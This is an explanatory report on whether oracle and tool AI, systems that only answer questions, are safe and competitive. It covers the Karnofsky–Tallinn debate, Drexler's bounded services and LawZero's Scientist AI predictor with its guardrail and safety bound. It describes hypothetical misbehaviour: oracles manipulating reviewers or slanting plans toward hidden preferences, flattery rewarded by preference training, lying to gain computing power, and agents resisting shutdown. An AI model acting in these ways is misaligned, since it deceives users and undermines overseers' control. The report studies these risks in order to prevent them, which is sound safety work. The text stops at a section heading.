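# Oracle AI and tool AI: are systems that only answer questions safe enough, and can they compete?

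## What oracle AI and tool AI mean

An oracle AI is a highly capable system that affects the world only by answering questions. A tool AI computes options and displays them for a person to use or discard, and it does not display them to further any goal of its own. Both differ from an agent, which chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. This report uses "answering system" for both oracles and tools when the difference between them does not matter.

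Interest in answering systems grew out of a worry about agents. A very capable agent might pursue a goal that nobody meant to give it, and nearly any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and keep people from switching it off. Researchers call these instrumental goals because they help the agent achieve its final goal. An answering system leaves every action to people. It could propose a cancer drug, for example, and a laboratory would decide whether to make it. The hope is that people could get much of the benefit of advanced AI this way and still control what happens.

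### Where the terms come from

The name "oracle" comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. It was in use by December 2005, when a contributor to the SL4 mailing list called the oracle Bostrom's preferred option. In *Re: Passive AI*, Bostrom (2005) replied that this "might be too strong", since he had no settled opinion, but explained why an oracle could be easier to get right than an AI with a mandate to remake the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute, which researched the dangers of advanced AI, objected in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that a system needs goals even to decide how to think, so one that only answers questions still has goals.

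The idea of tool AI has a different source. In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute and called Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the institute. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was also on the call. Karnofsky asked why a computer that can predict the outcome of each possible action should not just report its predictions. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) argued the point by email until 24 June.

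Two texts made the debate public in 2012. In May, Karnofsky published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, and the part about tools was reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012). In June, *Minds and Machines* published the most cited study of oracles, *Thinking inside the box*, by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012). They define an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions, and conclude that it might be safer than unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous.

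*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) compares oracles with genies, sovereigns and tools. An oracle answers questions, like a clerk at a station's information desk who tells passengers when the next train leaves and lets them decide what to do. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one, like a taxi driver who takes a passenger to an address and then waits for another fare. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to operate in the world, possibly over a very long time, like a transport authority that has standing orders to keep the city moving and decides for itself which roads to close. Google Maps, Karnofsky's own example, is a tool because it shows several routes but doesn't drive the user to the destination.

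### Karnofsky's two steps

Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that differ only in their last instruction. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the data they already have. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the best action, the intermediate effects it would probably have, and other actions that score well, while an agent executes the best action.

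He had sketched the same program for Tallinn a year earlier. It turns the user's request into a scoring function, goes through a list of possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, and keeps whichever action has scored highest so far. In symbols, it finds

A* = the action *a* that maximises U(f(*a*, D)),

where D is the data, f predicts what would follow from *a*, and U scores that outcome as the user asked. Then comes a single line that reports A*. Replace "report" with "execute" and the program is an agent.

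A tool works from a fixed set of data, D. If more data would help, it suggests collecting more but does not collect any itself. It scores only the actions on its list and does not try to maximise anything about how it displays them. Karnofsky therefore sees no reason to expect it to trick the user, though it may misread a question and rank a bad option first. He considers it a category error to describe such a program as "wanting" something.

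His tool differs in this respect from an oracle that has the goal of answering well, though both take in a question and give back an answer. For such an oracle, each answer is an action chosen to best serve the goal, so what happens after the answer affects the choice. Yudkowsky's example of how this could go wrong is a universe full of tiny users who ask tiny questions and get fast, low-effort replies. The oracle would give a great many good answers, but the result would be a catastrophe. Karnofsky thought that designing a goal that leaves an AI "wishing" to answer helpfully was probably as hard as designing a benevolent AI. He also distinguished his tool from what he saw in *Thinking inside the box*, an agent with its own drives that people hold captive.

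"Oracle" describes a system's output channel and leaves open how the system produces its output, while "tool" describes that internal process. The entry *Oracle AI* on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate took place, includes a taxonomy by Luke Muehlhauser that uses this internal difference to divide oracles into those with goals and goal-free calculators. The calculators include predictors, which take a body of data and return a probability distribution over future data. An argument about one kind of oracle need not hold for the other, and people on both sides of the debate have often not said which kind they meant.

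Karnofsky's description defines a tool clearly but does not establish that anyone could build a highly capable one. He admitted he was "not highly confident" that intelligence consists of listing actions and scoring them as steps separate from execution. Tallinn objected that the function f, which predicts the consequences of any action in the world, has to be about as capable as the whole system, so writing it as one line hides most of what could go wrong.

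### What makes a system an agent

The definition of "agent" most used in this debate comes from LawZero, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's non-profit laboratory. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen, Fornasiere and colleagues, 2025) names three "pillars" of agency, each a matter of degree: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence.

Affordances are the actions open to a system. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview from the same laboratory, compares three systems. A weighing scale can only display a weight, a chess-playing robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.

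Goal-directedness is a system's tendency to select outputs because of the outcomes they bring about. LawZero tests for it by asking whether the system prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine does, since it favours winning over losing. An image classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities does not, but it would acquire a preference if its makers artificially gave one class double weight.

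In this scheme, intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. It can exist without the other two. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant but unable to act on the world.

An answering system should keep the pillar of intelligence, which is the reason for building it, and give up another. An oracle gives up nearly all affordances, while a tool gives up goal-directedness. LawZero's own design, a predictor called Scientist AI, aims to restrict both so that each safety measure has a back-up. In 2025 LawZero claimed that eliminating any one pillar would be enough to deal with most ways of losing control of an AI, but in its 2026 overview it claimed only that removing one "substantially reduces" the risks. The weaker claim fits oracles better, because an answer is still an affordance. Even a system confined to one computer can influence the people who read its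 output.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) leaves intelligence out of its account of agency and considers how rigid a system's preferences are, how far it operates without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal past obstacles. By that account, a less intelligent program that keeps pursuing a goal is more of an agent than a highly intelligent one that stops after each reply. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* accepts LawZero's three parts of agency but doubts that they stay separate, since enough intelligence could lead to the other two.

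### How one language model becomes a chatbot or an agent

Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, fit awkwardly into either category because of how companies train them and what software they put around them.

In predictive training, which comes first, the model receives a passage of text with the end cut off and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Formally, it minimises the average of −log q(next word | preceding words), where q is the model's probability. The text already exists and the model's output cannot change it, so this procedure does not reward steering events. For this reason *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* counts a pure text predictor as not goal-directed. But Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that a model that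 continues human writing well will often behave like an agent when the passage sets up a goal to pursue, because the people who wrote the text had goals.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer or a series of actions, a person or a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training aims to maximise the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is a reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In a game, the reward may be for winning. For chatbots, companies have people compare answers and then reward the model for giving the kind those people prefer. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) object in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that this rewards an output for its effect on whoever judges it. Flattery can then score as well as truth, and language models do tend to tell users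 what they want to hear.

A scaffold is the ordinary software around a model that feeds it inputs, calls tools and acts on its outputs. A chatbot needs only a simple scaffold, which passes the user's question to the model and prints the reply. An agent's scaffold runs a loop. It gives the model a goal, such as booking the cheapest morning train to Lyon, and prompts it for the next step. It carries out that step, perhaps by opening a timetable page, adds the result to the input and prompts the model again until the ticket is booked. The same model can be used in both products. It need not even have been trained with reinforcement learning, because a pure predictor with a goal in its input will produce roughly what a person with that goal would have written. Tallinn warned in 2011 that a trivial "master" program could repeatedly query an oracle and act on the replies, and Karnofsky agreed that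 this would probably be easy to add.

Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on where we draw its boundary. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) illustrates this with a thermostat: an observer can draw the device's boundary and interpret its goal in several ways. The choice of boundary matters in practice for language models, because a model that only answers questions may be part of a larger system that acts. And if reinforcement learning has shaped a chatbot's model, the fact that the chatbot can only print text is not evidence that the model lacks goal-directedness.

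### Weak alignment

In AI safety, "alignment" usually means that a system's goals match what people want, and in its strongest form that the system shares human values. People can ask less of a system that only answers questions. This report uses "weak alignment" to mean that a system answers truthfully and does not choose answers for their effects, whether or not it shares human values.

Suppose a government asks which of two dam designs will generate more power. A weakly aligned system gives its honest estimate, even if the more powerful design would flood a valley that the question didn't mention. A system that shared human values would bring up the valley. With weak alignment, the people asking have to supply the values and think of the valley themselves.

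In his 2005 message, Bostrom compared two possible instructions for a powerful AI. The first was to remake the world according to "humanity's extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's phrase for what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The second was to find the most accurate answer possible within five seconds, using only certain circuits and sources of information, and print it on ten pages. The second seemed easier to specify, which is a reason to settle for the less ambitious system. Bostrom conceded that somebody would have to limit who could ask questions, because a truthful answer to a terrorist would be dangerous.

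Bengio and colleagues define an honest predictor as calibrated, fair and non-strategic. A predictor is calibrated if events to which it gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time, and non-strategic if no preference about what follows from an answer influences that answer. A predictor can be truthful in this sense and still be wrong. For example, a forecaster who lacks data can meet both conditions and still miss a storm.

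The second half of the definition, about effects, matters most. According to the LessWrong entry, an oracle with goals of its own is safe only if those goals are fully compatible with human ones. In that case, its makers have already solved the hard problem and could build a benevolent agent instead. If that is right, weak alignment saves work only for a system that really does not choose its answers by their consequences.

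### Three questions to keep apart

On 24 June 2011 Tallinn wrote that he took Karnofsky to believe three things: that the first AI to match people in every intellectual task would be of the reporting kind, that it would have no side effects such as manipulative answers, and that nobody would use it to create another class of AI. Tallinn thought the number of conditions alone ("too many ANDs") put the chance of all three holding below 10 per cent, and that other evidence probably lowered it to less than 1 per cent. Karnofsky replied that this was not exactly his position but might be close enough.

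The safety of an answering system depends on how it selects its answers and what people do with them. Whether it remains an answering system depends on how further training changes the model and whether somebody wraps it in a loop that lets it act. Its ability to compete depends on customers and rivals, and the essayist Gwern Branwen has argued that agents will win. A perfectly safe oracle could still lose every customer to agents, and a chatbot that flatters its users can sell very well.

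## The case that an answering system needs only weak alignment

The argument that weak alignment is enough began with ordinary software such as Google Maps, which scores each route on things like distance and likely traffic. A user who dislikes the best route can change the settings and get another. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky points out that Google Maps gains nothing when the user follows the route. An observer could describe any behaviour as maximising some invented score, but no such score drives Google Maps.

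Karnofsky said the other software he knew of worked in much the same way, from Google Search to the chess engine Rybka. Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, acted when it played, but it could just as well list its top candidate answers with a score for each. Programmers could already make "report" the last instruction in all of these systems. Software also kept overtaking people in surprising new areas. He concluded that the default expectation should be a general AI that runs as a tool, and he complained that the Singularity Institute had assumed it would be an agent.

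Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, read a draft of the full critique, which Karnofsky published as *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Muehlhauser thought the part about tools was wrong but admitted that the institute had not answered it in clear writing. Yudkowsky answered that year in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, where he renamed the proposal "non-self-modifying planning Oracles".

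The argument is weakest where it moves from route planners to general AI, because Google Maps doesn't need to write software or understand people. Tallinn had already raised this objection in his emails with Karnofsky (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). He suspected that a general version of Google Maps would be safe only if it fell well below human level at something crucial, such as programming or predicting what people will do. Otherwise, he suspected, it would be an oracle, and it seemed safe because Karnofsky was picturing it working on narrow problems.

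Karnofsky thought a tool could be general. He wrote that computers had overtaken people at arithmetic almost overnight once programmers knew the procedure, without needing to rewrite their own code. A good enough understanding of how to turn data into predictions might have the same result. This picture of a general tool is coherent, but it depends on programmers understanding the procedure they write down, and the engineers who train today's language models mostly do not understand the procedures those models learn.

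### Why people can survive an oracle's mistakes

*Thinking inside the box* makes a more modest case about systems that may well have goals of their own. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom see no strong reason why AI should stop at human-level intelligence, and researchers had found it considerably harder than expected to solve the problem of flawed goals in more powerful systems. The paper therefore looks at oracles, which have less power to pursue a bad goal because they act only through their answers. But an oracle may still have a bad goal, and people act on its answers. Bostrom later warned in *Superintelligence* that an oracle might recruit people as unwitting tools.

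A person who reads the answer before anything happens can make up for much of what the system lacks. Suppose a city asks an AI to cut its electricity bill without telling it that the hospital must stay open. An agent might switch off the hospital's power, whereas an oracle would only recommend doing so, and an official could reject the recommendation.

Reviewing an oracle's answers before acting on them could prevent many bad actions. Let *e* be the share of decisions that the system gets wrong, and *d* the share of wrong answers that reviewers catch. An agent carries out bad actions at the rate *e*, while an oracle's users do so at the rate *e*(1 − *d*). If both systems are wrong once in a hundred decisions and reviewers catch nine errors in ten, a thousand decisions lead to ten bad actions by the agent and one by the oracle's users.

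This treats *d* as fixed, which is reasonable only if the oracle's errors are accidents. An oracle that chose its answers for their effects would favour bad answers that reviewers were likely to approve, and *d* could fall towards zero. Weak alignment therefore has to rule out choosing answers for their effects.

### Answers that are cheap to check, and answers that are not

How much alignment an oracle needs also depends on what people ask it, because some answers are much easier to check than to find. The prime factors of 8,051 are 83 and 97. Finding them takes some trial and error, but anyone can multiply them to confirm the product and quickly check that both are prime. The difference in difficulty is far larger for a number six hundred digits long. No publicly known method lets today's computers factor a well-chosen number of that size in a reasonable time, yet a laptop can check a proposed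 answer almost at once.

A user who asks an oracle for the prime factors of a number doesn't need the oracle to be honest, because multiplying the factors together exposes a false answer. An oracle with goals of its own would also have almost no way to advance them through its answer. Every whole number above 1 has exactly one set of prime factors, so the oracle can only return the right answer, a wrong answer that fails the check, or no answer.

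Formal proofs are nearly as good. A simple program can check that each line follows from earlier ones, however sophisticated the system that wrote the proof. A theorem may have many valid proofs, so the oracle has some choice about which one to give, but it can't get a false theorem past a sound checker. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means.

Suppose a government asks how to raise employment over ten years, and the oracle returns 400 pages of proposals on taxes, ports and energy. Economists can check the arithmetic and strike out anything absurd. But they can't run the country twice to compare the plan with an alternative, and by the time the employment figures arrive, the government has carried out much of it. Perhaps a thousand different plans would satisfy the economists, and the oracle determines which one they see. If it had a preference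 of its own, say for more data centres, it could choose a plan that served that preference without writing anything false.

So the oracle doesn't need to be aligned for the factorisation, because the user can check the answer by multiplying the factors. For the economic plan, the oracle has to be both truthful and indifferent between the thousand plans. Many of the questions people would most want superhuman advice on look more like the economic plan.

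### Drexler's bounded services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, extended the case from single programs to an economy of AI. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translating, designing aircraft and proving theorems. He calls the full collection "comprehensive AI services". It would be general because one of the services is developing new services. When no existing system can do a job, development systems build and test one that can, so no single system needs every ability.

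Drexler's main example is translation, a task that ends once the system has turned one text into another. The best possible translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, so a system can know a great deal about the world and still have a small task. Drexler argues that strong optimisation would keep it on that task. If developers select systems for both quality and efficiency, any computation spent on something else counts as waste, so he expects such systems to have none to spare for planning world domination.

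Drexler also uses Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If so, he reasons, a highly intelligent system can have a small goal that ends when the job does. The usual reasons to seek resources and resist being switched off apply to goals of indefinite scope that concern the indefinite future, so intelligence alone doesn't give a system those reasons.

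A task as broad as curing cancer is a harder test. Nate Soares, of the former Singularity Institute, had warned that a superintelligent system given this task might steal resources and kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that the task can be divided so that no single system has the job of curing cancer by any available means. Some systems would model biology or run experiments in particular laboratories, and others would compare research proposals or predict which ones people would object to. People would still oversee funding and clinical trials, as laws and institutional rules already require.

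Karnofsky has to separate scoring from execution inside a program, whereas Drexler separates components from each other, so that engineers can control what information each one receives, how long it keeps it and what it can send out. They can do this without understanding how a component works inside, which makes Drexler's version a better fit for neural networks. It also allows several systems to produce competing plans and criticise each other's, so the economists in the earlier example would not have to depend on one oracle. But AI companies have since built general models that translate, write code and plan, and one such model offers fewer boundaries to control than the specialised parts Drexler expected.

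#### Advice that has nothing to gain from acceptance

Planning services can do harm by overselling their advice. Drexler thinks designers can avoid this through what they optimise for. If rejected advice counts as worth nothing, a system optimised to produce results maximises *p* × V, where *p* is the chance that the client follows the advice and V is the value of the outcome if they do. Suppose V is 100 and a frank presentation persuades the client 40 per cent of the time. The advice then scores 40. If exaggerating the benefits raises the chance to 90 per cent, the advice scores 90, so optimisation favours exaggeration.

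Drexler proposes scoring the advice only by V, the value of the outcome if the client follows it. The frank and exaggerated versions then both score 100, because the score no longer includes the chance that the client accepts the advice. He also suggests that the system offer several options with different costs, benefits and risks, and let the client choose.

This rule removes a motive to deceive, but it neither penalises exaggeration nor rewards honesty. Developers would need another way to encourage honesty, such as a separate score for accurate forecasts. They would also have to adopt the rule, and training a chatbot on which answers people prefer, as a company might, is closer to rewarding *p*. Drexler himself expects competition to favour systems whose advice is appealing rather than good, as it already does with news stories.

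### Using a safe oracle to build its successors

People who had a safe oracle could ask it how to build something better. As part of his case in 2012, Karnofsky argued that a general tool could help so much with designing safe agents that it would make all earlier work on the problem moot. In particular, people could use the tool to test a goal before giving that goal to an agent.

Suppose the users of a tool AI are considering an agent that would reduce the number of reported illnesses. They put that goal into the tool's scoring function and ask which action scores best. If the tool's answer is to close the clinics that report illnesses, they learn that the goal is a bad one without closing any clinics.

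Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, called this kind of plan "bootstrapping". He wrote *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* in 2019 to answer the objection that oracles would be too weak to compete. People can ask a weak oracle how to improve it, make the changes themselves, and repeat the process with the stronger oracle. They can also ask it how to design a safe agent. Byrnes added that oracles would make it easier to agree on a clear rule against more dangerous systems.

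Karnofsky imagined a process of improvement that stops after a set number of rounds, or at a set level of intelligence, and leaves people with a new tool. Drexler gets a similar result by separating the systems that develop AI from the systems they produce. A translation system doesn't need the ability to redesign translation systems, so developers can test a stable product before anyone uses it.

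But Karnofsky questioned how far a tool could improve itself. In the emails with Tallinn, he suggested that a general tool might be able to cure every disease and still not find changes to its own prediction method that it knew would improve it in every domain. Evolution had taken millions of years of trial and error in the real world to produce the human prediction method, and the tool would not have that opportunity. If he was right, successive oracles might soon stop improving, though they could still help people design a safe agent.

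Checking the design of a new AI is a more serious difficulty. It is much closer to checking the economic plan than the factorisation, since a flaw may not show up in any test that people think to run. Small risks also add up over the rounds. If each new oracle has a 95 per cent chance of being as safe as the one before, and these chances are independent, the chance of ten rounds without a failure is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent.

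None of this shows how to build the first safe oracle. Byrnes said he was assuming oracles that always give honest and non-manipulative answers. One reader replied that building an oracle that is not secretly an agent seemed as hard as any of the other problems. In 2022 Byrnes added a note that the post had some errors and was "certainly not reflective" of his thinking by then.

### What the case assumes

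The case rests on four assumptions: people can separate the calculation from the action, the display accurately reflects what the system calculated, the system has no goals concerning what happens after it answers, and a competent person makes the decision. Supporters of answering systems have conceded that each is open to doubt.

Karnofsky was unsure about separability from the start. In 2012 he accepted that some routes to general AI might rule out a tool, such as copying a human brain and enhancing it without understanding how it works. By 2016, when he was at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, he thought this problem was more likely to arise. Karnofsky (2016) summarises how his views had changed. The longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, explains that with reinforcement learning, an effective agent may be much easier and faster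 to build than an effective tool. A system trained this way need not produce a list of scored options for anyone to read. He still saw potential in tools, but also a greater risk that the approach would prove infeasible.

In the same document, Karnofsky revised his guess that people would generally be able to see how an AI reached its conclusions. He now thought that deep learning, the method behind modern neural networks, made this extremely hard. His tool was supposed to summarise its own calculation honestly. A neural network's explanation of an answer is another output, so people need another way to check whether it describes the calculation that took place.

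Tallinn doubted that anyone could easily pick out a class of AI systems that maximise nothing and so have no stake in the outcome. Almost every AI contains parts that maximise something, and an oracle might in effect maximise the probability that its answer is true. He proposed a test in which an oracle's designers ask it an extremely hard question, such as whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, and explain what guarantees that its search for an answer will have no harmful side effects. Karnofsky's tool partly meets this test, because it works from fixed data on its existing hardware. Drexler sees "no bright line" between agents and other systems, and warns that the AI services he proposes could behave like an agent when people connect them, even if each is safe on its own.

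The person who decides has to be well-meaning as well as competent. Karnofsky agreed in 2011 that his tool would be enormously dangerous because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user who was willing to let other people impose checks. Competence matters because a plan can do exactly what the user asked and still be a disaster. One reader of his 2012 post imagined someone who asks a tool for peace on earth and presses Enter to carry out its best plan. Two years later, humans are extinct and only crickets are left. Karnofsky's tool would display the intermediate effects of such a plan, including human extinction, but this would help only if the user read about them before pressing Enter.

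## The case for a predictor trained to have no goals

Karnofsky and Drexler both relied on systems that have no goals for what happens after they answer, but neither explained how to train a neural network to be like that. Scientist AI is LawZero's attempt to do so. Its central part is a predictor that takes a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and returns the probability that the statement is true.

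LawZero first proposed the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* in 2025. The overview by Fornasiere and colleagues followed in 2026, and LawZero's *Research* page describes LawZero's version as a generator of ideas overseen by a neutral estimator. In July 2026 Bengio and colleagues published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which adds a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, Bengio said his work on the mathematics was the main reason he had become more optimistic. By then he had been working on it for about eight months.

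Earlier work on oracles, including *Thinking inside the box*, was mostly about how to contain a superintelligence that already existed and might already have goals. Bengio and colleagues want to train the system so that it is unlikely to form preferences. Their proposal, Scientist AI, changes the training data mainly so that the predictor doesn't pick up human drives, such as self-preservation, and changes the training objective mainly so that nothing rewards the predictor for pleasing or manipulating people.

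### Following one medical claim through the system

Suppose a company says that its new pill, Zelmiran, prevents migraines. Thousands of people repeat the claim online, a neurologist writes that the pill is no better than a placebo, and researchers running a trial have counted how many attacks their patients had each month. The pill and all the numbers about it below are invented.

The first stage, contextualisation, rewrites each source as a statement that is definitely true. The company's claim becomes "The manufacturer's website stated in March 2026: Zelmiran prevents migraines", and the neurologist's letter is rewritten the same way. The two records are consistent even though the two people contradict each other. LawZero calls such a record a communication act. Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven results may enter the data as plain facts. The trial's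 monthly counts could therefore go in as facts, while its authors' conclusion that the pill works would be recorded as a communication act.

An ordinary language model would answer a question about the pill Zelmiran as some kind of person would. From the start of training, Scientist AI marks facts and communication acts differently, so a user can ask it either what a neurologist would say about the pill or whether the pill works.

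The records don't establish whether the company's claim is true, so the predictor has to learn to estimate this in training. Whenever it learns from a record of somebody asserting X, the truth of X has to be among the hidden variables (things nobody has observed directly) that explain the record. "Zelmiran prevents migraines" is then a hidden variable, and the predictor must give it a probability even though nobody can supply the right answer.

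The probability it should give is the Bayesian posterior, which is what remains of an initial belief after weighing all the evidence. In symbols, the target for a statement *y* in a context *x* is

Pₙ(*y* | *x*) = P₀(*y* | *x*, Dₙ),

where P₀ is the initial belief, or prior, and Dₙ is the dataset of *n* records. The prior can be one that favours hypotheses with short descriptions. Suppose it gives Zelmiran a 20 per cent chance of working, and the trial's counts had a 60 per cent chance of turning out as they did if the pill works and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't. The posterior is then

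(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6.

The company's claim doesn't change this figure if the company would have said the same about a useless pill. The thousands of posts that copy the advertisement don't change it either, because the advertisement already explains them. A model trained to imitate text, by contrast, would tend to repeat the claim because it appears thousands of times in the training data.

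No computer can calculate the exact posterior probability of every statement about the world, so a neural network is trained to approximate it. The training objective is a score, J, that equals zero only if every answer matches the posterior. The network's answers are honest to the extent that they match it.

#### How the system reasons and what it releases

The predictor can answer at once or first reason with the help of a second model, the Explainer. The Explainer proposes intermediate statements that bear on the question, and the predictor gives each a probability. For Zelmiran, one such statement might be "The patients could tell whether they had the real pill". Suppose the predictor gives this a 25 per cent probability. It gives the pill a 30 per cent chance of working if the patients could tell and 70 per cent if they couldn't. The weighted average is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.7, which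 is again 60 per cent.

If the predictor gave those figures for the two cases and still answered 95 per cent, its numbers would be inconsistent, and training would penalise that. This partly provides the honest summary that Karnofsky wanted from his tool, because the answer depends on the statements in the explanation. A fast answer given without the Explainer lacks this protection.

A scaffold of ordinary code then determines whether the user sees the figure of 60 per cent. It queries the predictor for the probability of some harm if the system releases the answer, and for the probability of the same harm if it gives no answer. The designers choose the harm and how large an increase to tolerate. Bengio and colleagues call this check the guardrail. It compares log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so that a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand counts as a large change. If releasing the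 figure for Zelmiran raises the chance of a serious injury from 1.0 to 1.1 in a thousand, the log-odds rise by about 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the scaffold releases the answer.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example of a question that fails the check. A user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that it would, but also a 30 per cent chance that telling the user would lead to harm, so the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead of a number. Bengio also wants the system to estimate how reliable its answers are, so that it can decline questions on which it is unreliable. When a forecast would change the event it is about, the scaffold must also choose which number to release.

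The guardrail is based on the assumption that giving no answer is safe, but a patient who gets no answer about Zelmiran might buy something worse. Bengio and colleagues accept that cases where giving no answer is itself risky need a separate analysis.

### What training may not reward

Consequence-invariant training never rewards or selects a model for the effects its answers have once it is deployed. LawZero explains why this matters with the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict his team's result. He can make his forecast correct by predicting a defeat and then losing on purpose. Bengio made a similar point to 80,000 Hours about older plans to train oracles by reinforcement learning. He said an oracle rewarded for accurate predictions far into the future might lie now to get more computing power later, or even kill everyone because a world without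 people is easier to predict.

The rule forbids reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also forbids rewarding the answers that users like best, rewarding answers for consequences that the predictor merely forecasts, and choosing between saved versions of the model by how well they did after release. Suppose one version gives Zelmiran a 60 per cent chance of helping a typical patient and another gives 95 per cent. Patients who read the second forecast expect relief, and more of them report it, so the second version looks more accurate. Developers who kept it for that reason would be selecting for influence over patients.

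Developers may instead compare the two versions on the fixed dataset. They may also add the patients' outcomes to the dataset for a later training run, as more evidence for the predictor to explain. They may train the predictor to answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers, as long as its score depends on how well it predicts and not on what its answers lead to.

The predictor must not choose answers for their effects, even good ones, so developers can train it to forecast deaths accurately but not to adjust its answers to save lives. LawZero concedes that this kind of training "does not thereby produce a saint". Any preference between outcomes has to be built into the scaffold, where people can read and audit it.

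#### A mathematical test of indifference

Bengio and colleagues also define indifference mathematically, by considering a swap of heads and tails in every coin toss after training. If the coins are fair, the original and swapped futures are equally likely under the prior, given the past. Consequence-invariant training must treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart the same way. An objective that favoured predictors whose answers brought about heads would violate this requirement. Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior satisfies it, so the target of training does not favour heads in this way.

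The test has gaps, as an example from Bengio and colleagues shows. A marker moves one step left or right along a line, and the forecast influences which way it goes. Swapping left and right rules out a predictor that always steers the marker to +10, because an indifferent predictor would have to steer it equally towards −10. But the swap doesn't rule out steering towards 0, because 0 stays in the same place when left and right are swapped. They add that the property is hard to certify from a system's behaviour, and that they haven't yet worked out exactly how the mathematical version relates to the plain rule about rewards.

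### The safety bound

Real training stops short of the posterior, and an imperfect predictor could be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm above a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. Their theorem states that at every step of training

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

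R_shell describes networks before training. If a vast number of networks with random settings were sorted into bands by how far their answers are from the posterior, some fraction of the networks in each band would be dangerous. R_shell is the largest of those fractions.

C_bad limits how much training can multiply the fraction of networks that are dangerous within any band. Suppose two in a million random networks in a band are dangerous, but twenty in a million trained networks in the same band are. Training has then multiplied the fraction by ten, so C_bad must be at least ten.

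The proof is short. In every band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most C_bad times the fraction before training, which is at most R_shell. The overall probability is an average of the fractions after training, weighted by how often training lands in each band. An average can't exceed its largest value, so the overall probability is at most C_bad times R_shell.

The strength of the bound depends on the size of its factors. In an invented example where R_shell is one in a million and C_bad is 100, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000. If C_bad is instead a million, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because every probability is at most 1.

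Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either factor in practice. The case for safety therefore depends on their reasons for thinking both are small.

#### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

Their argument about R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. They imagine Scientist AI as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm its users. To allow that harm, the predictor would have to miss the danger at, say, 100 critical moments with each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction of predictors that make all 10,000 is 0.01 to the power 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

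They offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number is so small because it treats the mistakes as independent. One flaw, such as a failure to count emotional dependence as a harm, could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If one predictor in a thousand had that flaw, the dangerous fraction would be at least one in a thousand, however many users there were. A hidden goal would also be a common cause. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues concede that their estimate of rarity could break down if the dangerous mistakes hardly affect the training score.

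They expect C_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training gives no signal about which predictors are dangerous, so it could favour them only by accident. This is plausible, and it is an advantage over training that rewards results. Bengio explained the intuition to 80,000 Hours by asking what evil could come from a randomly initialised network and answering "Not much". But the theorem needs a harder comparison, with random networks that happen to be as accurate as a trained one. Drawing networks at random would almost never produce one.

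The authors suggest a test that could disprove their claim that R_shell is small. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would show that R_shell is not small. Finding none would be weaker evidence, because the search might have missed them.

#### Whether the ideal predictor would be safe

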